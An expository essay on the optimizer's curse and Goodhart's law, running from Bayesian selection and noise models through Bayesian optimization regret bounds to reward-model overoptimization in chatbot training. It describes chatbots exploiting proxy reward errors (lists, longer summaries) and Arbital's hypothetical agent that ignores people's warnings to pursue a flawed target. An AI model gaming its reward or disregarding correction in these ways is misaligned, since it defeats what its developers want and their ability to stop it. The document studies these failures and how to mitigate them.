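Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, recommends conditioning on the selection more generally. He also observes that the adjustment to the likelihood can be read as a change of prior. In the formula above, the last factor could equally belong to the prior. The dispute with Dawid is then partly about which prior suits someone who makes inferences only after such a selection.

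Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian selective inference*, find the distinction between the professor's case and the teacher's somewhat arbitrary, and defend the adjustment as a safeguard with little downside. In their example, a researcher studies an effect only if a first sample looks promising. Adjusting for this selection increases the average length of her 90% intervals from 0.52 to 0.55. Without the adjustment, the intervals have the right coverage on average over the prior, but when the true effect is small, they contain it much less than 90% of the time. An analyst whose prior gives too little weight to small effects will therefore be overconfident. However, *Local asymptotics of selection models with applications in Bayesian selective inference* (2023) shows that with a fixed prior, the adjusted posterior can also be miscalibrated under repeated sampling.

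Yekutieli also ran a simulation to show the harm a poor prior does after selection. He generated 100,000 effects, most of them close to zero, and used a standard screening test to pick out 932 interesting ones. An analyst with the correct prior computed 95% intervals that contained the true effect in 95.3% of the selected cases. Another analyst used a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible and so does no shrinking. Her intervals contained the true effect in 95.1% of all 100,000 cases, but in only 65.4% of the selected ones. Checking her intervals against all the effects would have given her no reason to doubt her prior.

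### One option in a hundred

An error in the noise model can be even harder to notice. Suppose true values again follow a bell curve with variance 1, and the agent believes that the noise in every score has a standard deviation of 2. It multiplies each score by 0.2 and picks the option with the highest result. The agent is right about the noise for 99% of the options, but for the other 1% the standard deviation is 20.

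Among 10,000 options, about 100 are of this noisy kind, and the highest score among them averages about 50. No ordinary option scores close to that, so the agent picks a noisy one almost every time. It multiplies the score by 0.2 and expects a value of about 10, but the correct factor for a noisy option is 1/401, so the option is worth about 0.13. The best-scoring ordinary option scores about 8.6 and is worth about 1.7.

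Testing the agent's forecasts on randomly chosen options might not reveal the problem. Its forecasts are too high as often as they are too low, and a sample of 100 options has a 37% chance of containing no noisy ones. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but its model violates realizability because none of its hypotheses includes the noisy options.

Suppose the agent now knows that 1% of options have a noise of 20, but not which ones. For each score, it calculates the probability that the option is noisy and averages the two forecasts, weighted by that probability.

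| Score | Probability that the option is noisy | Forecast of the original model | Forecast with the noisy options in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 12% | 1.4 | 1.23 |
| 8 | 39% | 1.6 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 96% | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 4.0 | 0.05 |

The agent now picks an option with a score of about 7 instead of the one with the highest score. It expects 1.23 and gets 1.23 on average, so the disappointment is gone. It recovers nearly three quarters of the 1.7, but to recover the rest it would have to know which options are noisy.

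The agent doesn't need to get the 1% exactly right. If it believed that only one option in a thousand was noisy, it would pick an option with a score of about 8.2, expect a value of 1.5 and get 0.9. This loss is much smaller than when it gave noisy options zero probability.

### Goodhart's Curse

The repair worked because the agent knew what was wrong with its model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the optimizer's curse as it affects an agent with a proxy for human values. Arbital's article on the subject objects that Smith and Winkler's remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect estimates of the noise. If either has a large flaw somewhere, a search over enough options will probably find it and favour the options it affects.

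The corrected model of the last example has the same weakness. Suppose one of the 10,000 options has a noise of 2,000, which the agent's model does not allow for. The agent will assume that any enormous score comes from a noise of 20 and divide it by 401, which is far too little. It will choose this option in about 40% of searches. When it does, its forecast will average nearly 5, but the option will be worth practically nothing.

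Smaller flaws may do no harm until the search grows. If the 1% had a noise of 3 instead of 20, their best score among 10,000 options would average 7.9, below the 8.6 of the best ordinary option, and the agent would usually choose well. With a million options, the best noisy score would average about 12.2 and the best ordinary score about 10.9. The agent would then usually pick a noisy option, expecting a value of 2.4 and getting 1.2. This supports Arbital's claim that the curse gets worse with a more powerful search, but the damage also depends on the size of the flaw. It does not follow that flaws large enough to matter always exist.

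An agent that has doubts about its goal may still choose options on which its proxy is unreliable. Arbital explains this by distinguishing the true objective, the formal target that the designers gave the agent, and the agent's current estimate of that target. Further learning brings the estimate closer to the target, but it can't correct a mistake the designers made in defining the target.

In Arbital's illustration, the designers define human values by some procedure applied to human brains. At first the agent knows little about brains, so it treats people's warnings as evidence about its target and behaves cautiously. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and finds that the target, as defined, is best satisfied by giving people heroin. It is now certain about the target, so it learns nothing from people shouting at it to stop. The definition was wrong from the start, but the agent's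 uncertainty had kept it from acting on the error.

The designers could try to make the uncertainty permanent, but if no evidence can reduce it, warnings can't affect it either. They could make the agent extremely averse to risk, but it might then never act, and they would be tempted to exempt cases that looked safe. Any mistake in the exemptions would be another flaw for the search to find. Armstrong hopes that the agent's candidate objectives could include the ideal one and that it could keep enough weight. If that is possible, it answers this argument, because the target would not be wrong.

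### When a higher score stops helping

Arbital's article notes that nobody had yet written out convincing conditions for the curse. It also mentions Garrabrant's observation that if the proxy and the true objective follow correlated bell curves, choosing the highest proxy is still the best policy and usually gives very good results. Later work found that much depends on the error's *tail*, or how quickly larger errors become rarer.

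If errors follow a bell curve, fewer than 1% of those above four standard deviations also exceed five. Under a power law in which the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, about half of the errors above 4 are also above 5. An extreme score requires an unlikely combination of true value and error. If both follow bell curves, the most likely combination includes a fair amount of each. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, the most likely explanation is one huge error.

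Suppose the error is independent of the true value, and the agent picks at random among options whose score is above some threshold. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the pick grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average rises at first and then falls back to the average across all options.

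*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between the proxy and the true objective among the top-scoring fraction of options. When both follow bell curves, this correlation approaches zero extremely slowly as selection tightens, and the true objective keeps improving. When the true objective is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average value of the selected options plateaus, which the paper calls weak Goodhart. If the error follows a power law instead, the correlation turns negative and selecting harder reduces the true objective, which the paper calls strong Goodhart.

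Strong Goodhart can begin even under mild selection. As a rough rule for power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that an agent whose proxy correlates at 0.9 with the true objective should select no more narrowly than about the top half of its options. Under this rule, the limit is the top 14% at a correlation of 0.99, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

These results apply to an agent that ranks options by raw score. A Bayesian who knew the exact distribution of the errors would discount the extreme scores, as the agent with the corrected noise model did. But she would need to know how common very large errors are, which is hard to estimate from a modest sample because it contains few or none.

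Assuming that the error is independent of the true value is also strong and optimistic. It makes a better option always more likely to pass the threshold than a worse one, so selection can be useless but can't do worse on average than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this guarantee no longer holds when the error depends on the true value. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the true objective, but its tail is heavier where the objective is lower. As the agent selects harder, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit.

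Selecting options by a proxy can work poorly even when the proxy's error is smaller for the best options. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with variance 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 for options worth between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others, so the proxy is exact for every outstanding option. But outstanding options are so rare that nearly all extreme scores come from mediocre options with large errors. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the selected options levels off at 1, whereas the average would keep rising if every option had noise with a standard deviation of 2.

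In many of the cases that worry people, it is misleading to think of the error as noise. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a model in which the proxy leaves out part of what matters. Suppose an agent cares about happiness x and beauty y, its true objective is x + y, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y be at most 20, with neither below zero. If the agent maximizes x alone, it ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. This lowers its total from 6 if it started with 3 of each, but raises it slightly from 4 if it started with 2 of each, because it had less beauty to lose. The harm comes from moving resources away from beauty, so there is no random error whose distribution the agent could learn.

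*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption from the tail results and distinguishes Goodhart effects of different strengths. Anyone applying such results still has to specify how the error depends on the true value in their particular case, because a theorem can't supply that.

### Corrections in current use

Businesses face the optimizer's curse whenever they test several versions of a web page and adopt the winner. Berman and colleagues compared the available corrections in simulations, some of them based on data from a commercial testing platform, and found that the best way to predict the winner's performance depends on how much the versions differ. When they differ greatly, the uncorrected estimate is most accurate. When they are nearly equal, *cross-fitting*, which picks the winner with one part of the data and estimates its value with another,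 works better. For choosing a version rather than forecasting its performance, the uncorrected estimates are hard to improve on because they use all the data.

Such corrections generally assume that the estimates were unbiased before anyone selected among them. This assumption is reasonable when everyone in a group gets the same version and the analyst only takes averages, but it is much less safe when a statistical model predicts which treatment suits which person. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) surveyed 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from such decisions. In all but two, the researchers used a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new decisions.

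Bastani and colleagues show that the gains can be illusory even when the model is accurate and well calibrated and a second model, trained on separate data, is used to evaluate its decisions. Researchers usually cite these conditions to defend their results. Modern methods pull estimates towards zero where data are scarce, and two models trained on different halves of the data will do this in the same places. Suppose a placement is worth −10 to some rare group, and both models estimate it at −2. If the alternative is worth −5 and both models estimate that correctly, the first model will choose the −10 placement and the second model's estimates will support that choice.

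One simulation tested how large the effect could be when assigning refugees to cities, a task for which published studies had reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. In the simulation, no assignment could do better than a random one, yet the standard method consistently reported a gain of around 60%.

The published gains may still be real. If earlier assignments were random, researchers can estimate the gains without the predictive model by counting only the people who happened to be sent where the new method would have sent them. This estimate becomes very noisy when there are many possible assignments, because few people will have received the right one. Before publishing, Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism with two of the refugee-matching teams, and one team responded with an evaluation that did not rely on a model and did establish gains.

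## Bayesian optimization and what its guarantees assume

An engineer who can build and test a design doesn't have to rely on a model's estimate of how well it works. *Bayesian optimization* is a family of search methods for cases where such tests are possible but slow or expensive. These methods fit a *surrogate model*, a statistical model of the test results that is quick to evaluate, use it to choose what to test next, and refit it after each test. They favour options with high surrogate estimates, which exposes them to the optimizer's curse. Yet researchers have proved that the average loss of some of these methods shrinks towards zero. The assumptions behind those proofs help to explain when a Bayesian agent can safely search for high scores.

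### Choosing where to measure

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the example of finding the hottest place in a building by switching on battery-powered sensors one at a time. Each reading drains a battery, so the search should use few of them. It repeats four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate to the readings so far.
2. Choose the next location with an *acquisition rule*, which weighs the surrogate's predictions against its uncertainty.
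3. Take a reading there.
4. Add the reading to the data and start again.

The surrogate is usually a *Gaussian process*, a prior over whole functions under which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint bell curve. A *kernel* k(x, x′) specifies how closely the values at two points vary together, and nearby points usually have a high correlation. After t readings, the posterior for the value at any point x is a bell curve with this mean and variance:

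μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here y_t lists the readings, K_t holds the kernel values between the measured points, k_t(x) holds those between the measured points and x, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance.

Suppose the prior at every point has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two points a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/2). The search measures one point exactly and gets 1. At a distance of 1 from that point, the posterior mean is 0.61 and the standard deviation is 0.80. At a distance of 3, the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is almost 1. A search that always chose the highest mean would keep measuring the first point, because the mean is highest there.

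GP-UCB, short for Gaussian process upper confidence bound, avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty:

x_t = the point x that maximizes μ_{t−1}(x) + √β_t σ_{t−1}(x)

If √β_t is 2, the next measurement in the example is at a distance of 1.27, where the mean is only 0.45 but the standard deviation is 0.89.

### Why the average loss shrinks

The *regret* of a search is the total value it loses by not choosing the best point x* every time:

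R_T = Σ [f(x*) − f(x_t)], summed over T rounds

Srinivas and colleagues proved that, with high probability, GP-UCB keeps this below

√(C T β_T γ_T)

where C depends only on the noise. The multiplier β_T grows logarithmically with T when the number of options is finite. The remaining factor, γ_T, is the *maximum information gain*, the most that any T readings could reveal about the function. For readings at a set of points with kernel matrix K, the information is ½ log det(I + K/λ), and γ_T is its largest value over all sets of T points.

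Readings give less new information when they are close together. If the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, the first reading at a point provides 1.20 nats of information and a second reading at the same point provides 0.32. A smooth function has few points that are unrelated to everything measured so far, so γ_T grows slowly.

| Kernel | Growth of γ_T | Regret bound, ignoring some logarithmic factors |
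|---|---|---|
| Linear in d inputs | d log T | d√T |
| Squared exponential (very smooth functions of d inputs) | (log T)^(d+1) | √(T (log T)^(d+1)) |
| Matérn with smoothness 2.5 (rougher functions, one input) | T^0.29 log T | T^0.64 |
| No correlation between options, and unlimited options | T | T, so no guarantee |

A bound that grows more slowly than T is called *sublinear*, and it implies that the average regret R_T/T goes to zero. If the bound is proportional to √T, quadrupling the number of readings halves the bound on average regret. The best point measured so far is at least as good as the average of the measured points, so its value gets arbitrarily close to the maximum.

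The proof has three steps. First, with high probability, the true function stays within √β_t posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean at every point in every round. Second, the chosen point has the highest upper limit, so that limit is at least f(x*). The regret at the chosen point is therefore at most the width of its interval, 2√β_t σ_{t−1}(x_t). Third, high regret requires a wide interval, and a reading where the interval is wide provides a lot of information. The total information available is only γ_T, so the search can't keep choosing such points.

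The theoretical multiplier, √β_t, is conservative. With a thousand options and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails, it starts at 4.4 and reaches 6.9 by round 1,000. Srinivas and colleagues got better results in experiments on simulated functions with a thousand options when they divided β_t by five.

The guarantee needs four things to be true:

- The function is a draw from the stated Gaussian process, or belongs to the kernel's *function space* with a bounded norm. This space contains functions as smooth as the surrogate's own predictions, and the norm measures how complex they are.
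- The kernel, including its scale, is right.
- The noise averages to zero whatever the search has done so far.
- Each reading measures the function that the agent wants to maximize.

When these conditions hold, the guarantee is strong, and researchers are still improving it. Iwazaki (2025) showed in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* that GP-UCB's regret grows roughly as √T for functions drawn from a known Gaussian process with a sufficiently smooth Matérn kernel.

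### When the function is outside the model

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, weakened the first assumption. They let the true function differ by up to ε, at any point, from the closest function that the model allows. The standard confidence intervals are then no longer valid. If the agent knows ε, it can widen them, and its regret bound gains a term proportional to

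ε T √γ_T

The average regret may then never reach zero. A second algorithm gets nearly the same bound without knowing ε. It works in phases, measuring wherever the surrogate is most uncertain and, at the end of each phase, dropping options that look poor.

No method can avoid a loss of order εT in general. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere except at a single point, where it equals ε. The zero function is in the model and differs from the true function by at most ε. But a search over a continuous range will almost surely never try that point, so every observed value will be zero and the loss will be ε in each of the T rounds.

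An agent can reduce ε by using a richer model. With many common kernels, functions in the kernel's space can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely if the agent allows a large enough norm. But allowing a larger norm widens the confidence intervals and increases the regret bound, so the search has to explore more.

Recent work has brought the upper bound close to the unavoidable loss. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) removed the factor √γ_T from the misspecification term for a large class of kernels, leaving about εT. *Bayesian Optimization on Networks* (2025) extended the analysis of misspecification to *Thompson sampling*, an acquisition rule that draws a random function from the posterior and measures the objective where that function is highest.

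The average regret can still vanish if the limit on the model's error shrinks as options get closer in value to the best one. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) assumes that the error at each option is at most a fixed fraction ρ of the gap between that option and the best one. The model is then exactly right about the best option, where the gap is zero. If ρ is below 1, the error is also too small for the model to rate any worse option as highly as the best one. The option with the highest modelled value is therefore the best option, so the assumption rules out Goodhart's law.

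### When the search estimates its own kernel

People rarely know how much a function varies, so they estimate the kernel's scale from the readings. This can undermine *expected improvement*, a popular acquisition rule that picks the point where the next reading should beat the best one so far by the largest average amount. *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (Bull, 2011) shows that the rule converges on the optimum of every function in the kernel's space if the prior is fixed, but that with the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the scale, it is almost certain never to get close on some smooth functions.

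The variance estimate divides a measure of the variation seen so far by the number of readings, n. For any function in the kernel's space, that measure has a fixed upper limit, so the estimate falls at least as fast as 1/n. The surrogate's uncertainty about regions the search has not visited therefore keeps shrinking. If the surrogate predicts that such a region is one unit worse than the best reading so far, and its standard deviation there is 1, the expected improvement is 0.083. At a standard deviation of 0.5 it is 0.0042, and at 0.25 it is 0.0000018. Even tiny expected gains close to known points soon exceed this, so the search stays near those points.

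Bull's counterexample is a reasonable function to optimize, but it is flat over some intervals, and the Gaussian process gives such functions probability zero. He restored convergence by leaving the division by n out of the estimate. The new estimate is an odd choice for someone who believes the model, but Bull warned against relying on the model too much. He also noted that any estimate of a function's norm will sometimes be badly wrong, because the function can look simple at every measured point and have a spike somewhere else.

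The searcher can avoid this problem with a much cruder method: spread the measurements evenly, following a plan fixed in advance, and then pick the best point of a fitted curve. The worst-case error then shrinks at the fastest rate any method can achieve. This is usually inefficient, but misleading readings can't affect where the searcher measures.

### When someone tampers with the readings

Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, added an adversary who can alter the readings, subject to a limit C on the total size of the changes. In their illustration, the adversary lowers every reading near the true maximum by a third of the maximum's height. GP-UCB soon abandons that region and samples around a lower peak for the remaining rounds. Because it never samples near the true maximum again, the adversary can stay within C by making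 no further changes, while the regret grows in proportion to T.

If the agent knows the adversary's total budget C, it can widen its intervals enough to avoid ruling out the true maximum before that budget runs out. This adds a term proportional to C√(γ_T T) to the regret, so for very smooth functions and a fixed C, the average regret still goes to zero. But if the adversary can change every reading by ε, C equals εT and this bound grows faster than T.

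A limit on the total size of the changes is also a strong assumption, since a single huge false reading can exceed it. At the earlier point with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.1, a false reading of −1,000 moves the posterior mean to −909 and leaves a standard deviation of 0.30. A reading of 0 would leave the same standard deviation. When the kernel and noise level are fixed, σ_t² depends on the locations of the readings but not their values, so a surprising reading never increases the Gaussian process's uncertainty.

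Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions*, assume a limit on the number of false readings but not on their size. Their algorithm treats a reading normally if it falls within some distance of an expected value, and gives it less weight the further outside that range it falls. In a search of T rounds, regret stays sublinear with up to about T^(1/4) false readings, which is on the order of ten when T is 10,000. With no false readings, the regret bound matches that of ordinary GP-UCB.

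If the algorithm updates the expected value as the surrogate improves, an adversary could shift the surrogate's predictions until genuine readings looked like outliers. The version that updates the expected value is guaranteed to handle only about T^(1/7) false readings, or roughly four in 10,000. These limits may be pessimistic, since the algorithms still worked with about T^(1/3) false readings in experiments.

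In all the failures described so far, the search stops looking where the best option is. Overestimates are much less persistent, because the search measures the overrated option. Genuine later readings would correct even a false reading of +1,000. About 500 of them at that point would bring its posterior mean down to 2, and the search would keep taking them because the point looked so good. After a false reading of −1,000, the search would have no reason to measure the point again.

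### When the agent never observes the true objective

By contrast, an agent that can't measure its true objective keeps choosing options that it overrates, and nothing corrects it. The agent described earlier chose among 10,000 scored options without knowing that about 100 of the scores were much noisier than the rest. It expected a value of about 10 from its pick and got almost nothing. A check of randomly chosen options could easily have missed the problem, but a single accurate measurement of the option it picked would have revealed a large error.

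Suppose this agent can measure true values exactly and works down its list from the highest score. It will measure about 33 noisy options that fall short of their scores before it reaches the highest-scoring ordinary option. The best of those 33 will be worth about 2.1 by luck, which is more than the 1.7 it could expect from that ordinary option. The agent does this with the same faulty noise model as before.

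The regret bounds depend on this kind of correction. In the proof, the interval at the chosen point limits the loss only because it contains the true value, and it narrows only because the agent measures the true function. If the agent measures a proxy instead, the proof still holds, but only for the proxy. The surrogate will predict the proxy accurately and its intervals will narrow, while regret on the true objective may grow in every round.

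With GP-UCB, the agent that cared equally about happiness and beauty but maximized only happiness would reach the same result as before, about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Its average regret on the proxy would go to zero, but it would lose about 2.4 on the true objective in every round, because the same resources could have produced 3.32 of each. More readings of happiness would only make it more certain of its choice.

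A bound on the proxy's error would limit the damage from optimizing it. If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε, the option it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the truly best one, because the proxy can overrate the first by ε and underrate the second by ε. Similarly, the regret bound in *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (2026) includes 2εT over T rounds when the assumed objective differs from the true one by up to ε. That term adds 2ε per round, however many rounds are run. The agent can't learn ε from readings of the proxy, and for the proxies that cause concern, the error may be very large at exactly the options a search would find.

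Past measurements of the true objective help, but they don't fully replace new ones. Maran and Szepesvári also analysed an agent that receives a fixed set of measurements at randomly chosen points, fits a surrogate and picks the surrogate's maximum. As the data grow, the error from noise disappears, but the error from the model's misspecification remains, multiplied by a factor. In earlier general bounds, this factor is the square root of the model's effective dimension, so a model with 100 effective dimensions could turn an error of 0.01 into 0.1. A more complex model can therefore do worse even with unlimited data. Maran and Szepesvári showed that the factor grows only logarithmically for some kernels.

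Even an agent that can measure its true objective must be able to survive its mistakes. A loss of 1,000 in one round out of a million adds only 0.001 to the average regret, so a sublinear bound allows an occasional very bad choice. That is acceptable when a bad choice only wastes a sensor reading. If it destroys something the agent can't replace, the agent may have no later rounds in which to use what it learned.

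## Learned reward models that report their uncertainty

A company that trains a chatbot wants helpful answers, but it can't pay people to grade every answer during training. It usually trains a *reward model* instead, a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and optimizes the chatbot to score highly on it. The score is a proxy for helpfulness, which the company can rarely measure directly during this optimization. A Bayesian reward model also estimates the uncertainty of each score, so the optimization can avoid answers with uncertain scores. In experiments, this has allowed considerably more optimization before answer quality declines, but it does little about wrong scores that have low estimated uncertainty.

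To collect training data, the company shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the *Bradley–Terry model* converts the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A difference of 1 between two answers' scores corresponds to a 73% probability that the higher-scoring answer is chosen, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The trained network gives each answer a single number, with no indication of how well the data support it.

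### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the chatbot writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest reward. Researchers usually measure the amount of optimization by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the new distribution of answers and the original one. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its original probability, with answers drawn from the new distribution.

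For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible answers by reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. If there are no ties, averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 3.2 nats for 64 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Beyond the first few, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many answers.

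*Reinforcement learning* changes the chatbot itself, so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Developers usually maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot:

average reward − β × KL(new chatbot ‖ original chatbot)

In a post on Goodhart's law, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original policy before the true objective began to fall. Reinforcement learning needs a larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement.

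### The rise and fall of the gold score

Measuring that fall directly would take a very large number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

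The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted to each proxy, the gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose its form from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data made the fall less severe. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early.

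Independent Gaussian noise can't explain these curves, because a higher proxy score would then always mean a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal error. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not at the lengths that optimization reaches.

*Direct alignment* methods train the chatbot on human comparisons without a separate reward model, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A fall is not inevitable, though. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) found one in 19.3% of its experiments in small simulated environments.

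Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They asked how the highest gold score a proxy can reach depends on the number of comparisons M used to train it. In their theoretical model, the improvement over an average answer is at most

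σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If σ is 1 and p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.58, and doubling the data raises that limit only to 3.77. Optimization beyond about log(pM) nats has nothing more to gain from the data and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

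In their measurements, too, extra data helped very slowly. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score of the smallest proxy grew in line with √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well. The researchers used the gold score to find each peak. A developer who has only the proxy can't do that and would need another way to tell when to stop optimizing.

### From a posterior to a penalty

A posterior over rewards might supply that sign. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating this posterior, describes *ensembles* as the most common approach. Developers train several reward models that differ only in their random starting point or the order of the data, and treat their scores as samples from the posterior. If the scores for an answer differ widely, the data don't determine how good it is.

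The *Laplace approximation* needs only one model. It starts from the best-fitting parameters and approximates the posterior around them by a bell curve, which is narrow in directions where a small change would fit the comparisons much worse. Developers may apply it only to the network's last layer, which multiplies a list of features φ, computed from the answer, by weights w. If the weights have posterior mean ŵ and covariance matrix Σ, the reward has

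mean μ = ŵᵀφ and variance σ² = φᵀΣφ

With either method, the developer then optimizes μ − λσ², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions subtract a multiple of the standard deviation σ instead, or use the lowest score in the ensemble.

Subtracting the spread doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, because an agent that maximizes expected reward uses the posterior mean and ignores the spread. If the model is right, using the posterior mean already removes the optimizer's curse, as Aouad and colleagues confirm in their theoretical model. The penalty therefore protects against a wrong posterior.

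Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the penalty from an imaginary adversary. The adversary replaces the posterior p with a worse distribution Q but must pay for the change, at a price of c per nat of divergence. The agent then values an answer at

min over Q of {average reward under Q + c × KL(Q ‖ p)} = −c log E_p[exp(−r/c)]

If p is a normal distribution, this equals μ − σ²/(2c). As c grows, the adversary has less influence and the value approaches the plain average. For a finite ensemble, the value approaches the lowest score as c approaches zero.

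Suppose answer A has a mean reward of 3 with a standard deviation of 2, while answer B has a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ranks higher by posterior mean, but B ranks higher under the adversarial rule with c at 1, which scores A at 1 and B at about 1.9. Hahami and colleagues also consider a common Bayesian reading of reinforcement learning, in which exp(r/β) is proportional to the probability that an answer is optimal. Averaging over the uncertain reward then *adds* σ²/(2β) to the mean, so with β at 1, A scores 5 and B about 2.1.

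The choice of λ therefore raises the same dispute over averaging and worst-case rules. But even the worst-case rule takes its variance from the posterior, and an ensemble of five estimates that variance with a typical error of about 71%, according to Hahami and colleagues.

### What ensembles achieve

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter chatbot. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Because human judges often disagree, the researchers ran the experiment both with correct labels and with a random 25% of the labels reversed.

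In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers (8.4 nats of KL divergence), the gold score never started to fall when the ensemble either penalized variance or used its lowest score. Averaging the scores prevented the fall with correct labels but not with noisy ones. Compared with a single proxy, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones.

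Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The conservative rules reduced the fall in gold score but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). With a single proxy, the penalty had to be twenty times as large (β = 0.2), which kept the chatbot so close to its starting point that it lost much of the possible improvement. With the ensemble, the chatbot could move much further before its gold score fell.

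With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew to about two and a half times its initial level when the chatbot maximized the average score, but rose by only about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that unpenalized optimization moved towards answers that some proxies overrated, and that the penalty largely prevented it from doing so.

These gains need not require much more compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score and found that one network with three output layers performed about as well as three separate reward models.

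Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied comparisons made by people, which may contain patterns that a gold model's labels lack. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for every task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models built from different language models disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

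This diversity made ensembles more useful. On a summarization task, a larger reward model judged the optimized summaries against those of the original system:

| Score used for best-of-n sampling | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Average of five that share an original language model | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different original language models | 90.0% |

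The most diverse ensemble lost about a third fewer comparisons than a single model. The method of combining the scores mattered less. Subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly with the smaller reward models, but the plain average usually did as well as any other method. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging away the models' separate errors, which requires no penalty for uncertainty.

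### Errors that every member shares

In Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the larger reward model's score fell less often with ensembles than with single models. But the larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. A separate language model that was not trained on those comparisons rated the answers as getting worse with further optimization in more cases.

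In the human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After the chatbot was optimized against the ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. On the summarization task, summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. Systems trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors. All the members of the ensembles rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalize.

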